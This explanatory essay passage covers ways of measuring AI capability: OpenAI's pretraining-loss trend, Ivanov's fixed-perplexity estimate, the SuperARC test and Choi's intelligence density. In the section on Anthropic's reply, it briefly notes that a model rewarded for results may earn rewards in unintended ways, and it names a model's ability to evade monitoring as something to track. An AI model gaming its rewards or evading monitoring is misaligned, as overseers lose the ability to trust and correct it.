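METR's researchers plotted OpenAI's figures for 13 models against time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. METR now puts the factor between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

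The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, much of the steep drop was delayed progress. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76, averaged over the time since GPT-4's release in March 2023, is about 0.04 a year, twice the old rate but only about a quarter of the new one. Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

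The shape of the curve could also come partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the test data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but mentions another possible fault. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the total surprise over a passage is 900 for each of two models. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0, although they predict the passage equally well. Testers can avoid the problem by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead.

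More surprisingly, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows no matching acceleration in 2026, and neither does a similar METR index. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a note METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in how well they use extra text, such as long written reasoning, to reach an answer. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly in prediction afterwards. Benchmark scores could then have risen at a steady pace throughout, while the loss measured only the improvement in prediction.

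### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, which developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three problems with basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples, with scores on a capability index called AECI.

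| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but its score is only the third highest, 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress must have come from later training, including the training that taught models to reason before answering.

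Pachocki would not dispute this, since he says that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. He also wants limits to take other measurements into account. The table is therefore a strong objection to using loss alone but a weaker one to his proposal.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change the number by adjusting their training or the format of the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than better pretraining, because a model rewarded for results may earn those rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. He has offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Each company measures loss on its own code, so at present outsiders can compare the slopes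 of the two curves but not their levels.

### How much a limit would miss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He used open-weight models because their developers publish the trained parameters, which lets anyone measure the models' loss. The 19 reasoning models he studied came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date.

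At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could slow progress by roughly half at most, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

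He calls that condition far from certain. Companies under a limit would move staff and computers from pretraining to the other methods, which might then improve faster than they did in his data. Those methods might also yield diminishing returns, because reinforcement learning builds on what the base model already knows. Data from a period without limits can't show which effect would be larger.

Ivanov's data answer one criticism of OpenAI's graph, that a test on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them on more code. He measured loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three results correlated strongly, and his estimate changed little with the type of text he used.

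A company that wants to stay under a limit also has a reason to make its model look worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but can be arbitrarily capable in every other way. A less obvious trick would be to halve the probability of every real token and give the other half to meaningless tokens. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5. The company could remove the meaningless tokens whenever anyone used the model.

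Faking a low loss is much harder than faking a high one, because a model can't give high probabilities to the right tokens in a text it has never seen unless it can predict them. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model predicts well. If the developer benefits from a high loss, a high loss is weak evidence that the model predicts badly, and using loss as a limit relies on this weaker evidence.

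### A measure without human scores

Pretraining loss avoids two of the three forms of anthropocentrism. Nobody judges the answers, because each prediction is scored against the next token in the text, and the result isn't relative to human scores. The third form remains because people wrote the text, or at least chose it. OpenAI's test, for example, favours whatever abilities help to predict OpenAI's code.

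Predicting text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a document contains "8,051 = 83 × 97". The writer may have started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,051 to predict the rest. Similarly, a person can copy down telescope readings without knowing any astronomy, but predicting the next reading may require a lot of it. So the writers' ability isn't an upper limit on what a model can learn from their text.

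A perfect predictor also has to predict people's mistakes. If a pupil who always forgets to carry writes "17 × 24 =", the best prediction is his wrong answer, even if the model can calculate the correct answer, 408. Predicting his answers perfectly requires at least some understanding of how he goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model can do harder mathematics than he can. To find out, testers would have to ask the model for the correct answer and check it another way.

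The average loss can also hide important abilities. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability it gives to such tokens from 1 to 90 percent. This large improvement in reasoning lowers the loss by only 0.0045, about a fifth of what OpenAI's models used to gain in a year. Slightly better prediction of variable names in code could lower it just as much. The loss weights tasks by how often they occur in the text, and nobody has shown that their frequency matches their importance.

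The loss also has a lower limit, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. Nobody knows where that limit is for OpenAI's code. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. Near the limit, a far better model could have only a slightly lower loss, much as a far better test-taker can hardly improve on a score of 99 percent.

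### SuperARC

Testers can avoid human text by using computer-generated data. In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues do this with sequences of digits, and they describe the result as a "human-agnostic" test for AGI and superintelligence. A system should be able to find a short program that produces a sequence and use that program to predict how the sequence continues.

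To choose sequences of different difficulty, the researchers estimate each one's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so for short sequences they use the Coding Theorem Method, which runs a very large number of tiny programs and counts how often each sequence comes out. If one program in 1,024 produces a certain sequence, that sequence's complexity is about 10 bits, because log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10. For longer sequences, they use the Block Decomposition Method, which combines the estimates for the parts.

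In the simplest task, models predict the last digit of a binary sequence. Some sequences are random, while others, called "climbers", look complicated but have a short recursive rule. The researchers gave this task to models that specialise in forecasting series of measurements. Lag-Llama predicted 70 percent of the climbers correctly, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50 percent expected from guessing. All three did about equally poorly on the random sequences, as expected.

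General language models had to produce a formula or program that generates a given sequence of numbers, and then find several different ways to generate it. The researchers sorted the answers into those based on familiar sequences such as the primes, those based on other mathematical rules, programs that simply print the sequence, and failures. As the sequences got more complex, the models' answers got longer and more often just printed the sequence. Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 did relatively well, and the models from Meta and Mistral did worst. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones.

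King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which announced an early version of the work, says the results show that leading language models are "still far from AGI or ASI". It also quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who took the results as evidence that such models "are not moving towards real intelligence". Those models are now long out of date, and their successors have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that AI can progress further only by combining language models with symbolic methods, such as explicit programs and logic. They add that developers are already doing this without admitting it. Recent systems do write programs and check proofs in Lean. But if every success with a program counts as a success for symbolic methods, it is hard to see what result could prove the claim wrong.

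A more basic difficulty with the test is that printing a truly random sequence in full is the best possible answer, because no shorter program exists. A model that prints 7, 3, 9, 1, 4 has failed only if the sequence had a rule to find. The researchers know that the sequences they generated from a short rule have one, but they can't be sure that the others don't.

They also use their own method of estimating complexity as the "gold standard" for the binary sequences. A system based on that method should do well on a test the method defines, so the fact that it beat the forecasting models is weak evidence that it is more intelligent in any wider sense. The estimates also depend on which kind of tiny programs the researchers run, which is a version of the problem of choosing a reference machine.

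The idea still has an advantage over an ordinary exam, because a system can get credit for doing better than its examiners. Suppose the testers generate a thousand digits with a program of 200 characters, and a model finds one of 90 characters that prints the same digits. Anyone can run the shorter program and compare the lengths without understanding how the program works. The testers can also keep making longer and more complex sequences, so the test needn't have a ceiling. The test would rank systems by their skill at finding short programs, and we would need other evidence to tell how far that skill extends to medicine or engineering.

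### Intelligence density

SuperARC measures the length of the descriptions a system finds. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, instead measures the length of the description of the system itself, and compares it with how much the system can do:

intelligence density = log<sub>2</sub> *N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other.

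Choi illustrates this with multiplication. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. A table with 10,000 entries of 7 bits each has a density of 13.3/70,000, or about 0.0002. (Choi gives 0.00005, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The method taught in schools needs only the 100-entry table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. For two numbers of *n* digits, its density is about 6.6*n*/800, which is 0.8 for 100 digits and 8 for 1,000.

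Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger, while its description stays the same length. A lookup table only memorises, because it needs new entries for new problems. Block's table of replies could pass a Turing test, but its density would be extremely low, about 10<sup>−400</sup> for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Legg and Hutter's measure could still rate the table highly.

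The criterion separates systems that generalise from those that memorise. Language models, human brains, chess engines and the school method of multiplication all count as knowing, so the criterion can't show whether a language model surpasses a person. Comparing densities doesn't help much either. Choi puts the brain's description at about 10<sup>14</sup> bits, so at multiplying 1,000-digit numbers a person with pencil and paper has a density about a hundred billion times lower than the method alone. Choi regards this as a consequence of the brain's ability to do many other things. Density also depends on the chosen level of description. Storing a model's parameters in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its density, even if its answers stay the same.

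A program that repeats its input causes more trouble for the definition. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify. For numbers of 1,000 digits it can produce 10<sup>1,000</sup> outputs, nearly all of them independent, so its density is about 33, four times that of the method for multiplying. Its density also grows without limit as the numbers get longer, so under the definition the program counts as knowing its subject, which is copying.

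Choi deliberately leaves correctness out of the formula, and describes a system that generalises but gives wrong answers as powerful but poorly calibrated. Whether an output is correct depends on the subject and, where the subject has no exact rules, on an evaluator. Two translation systems of the same size that can produce the same number of independent sentences have the same density, even if only one translates accurately. Somebody has to grade the translations to find out which one does.
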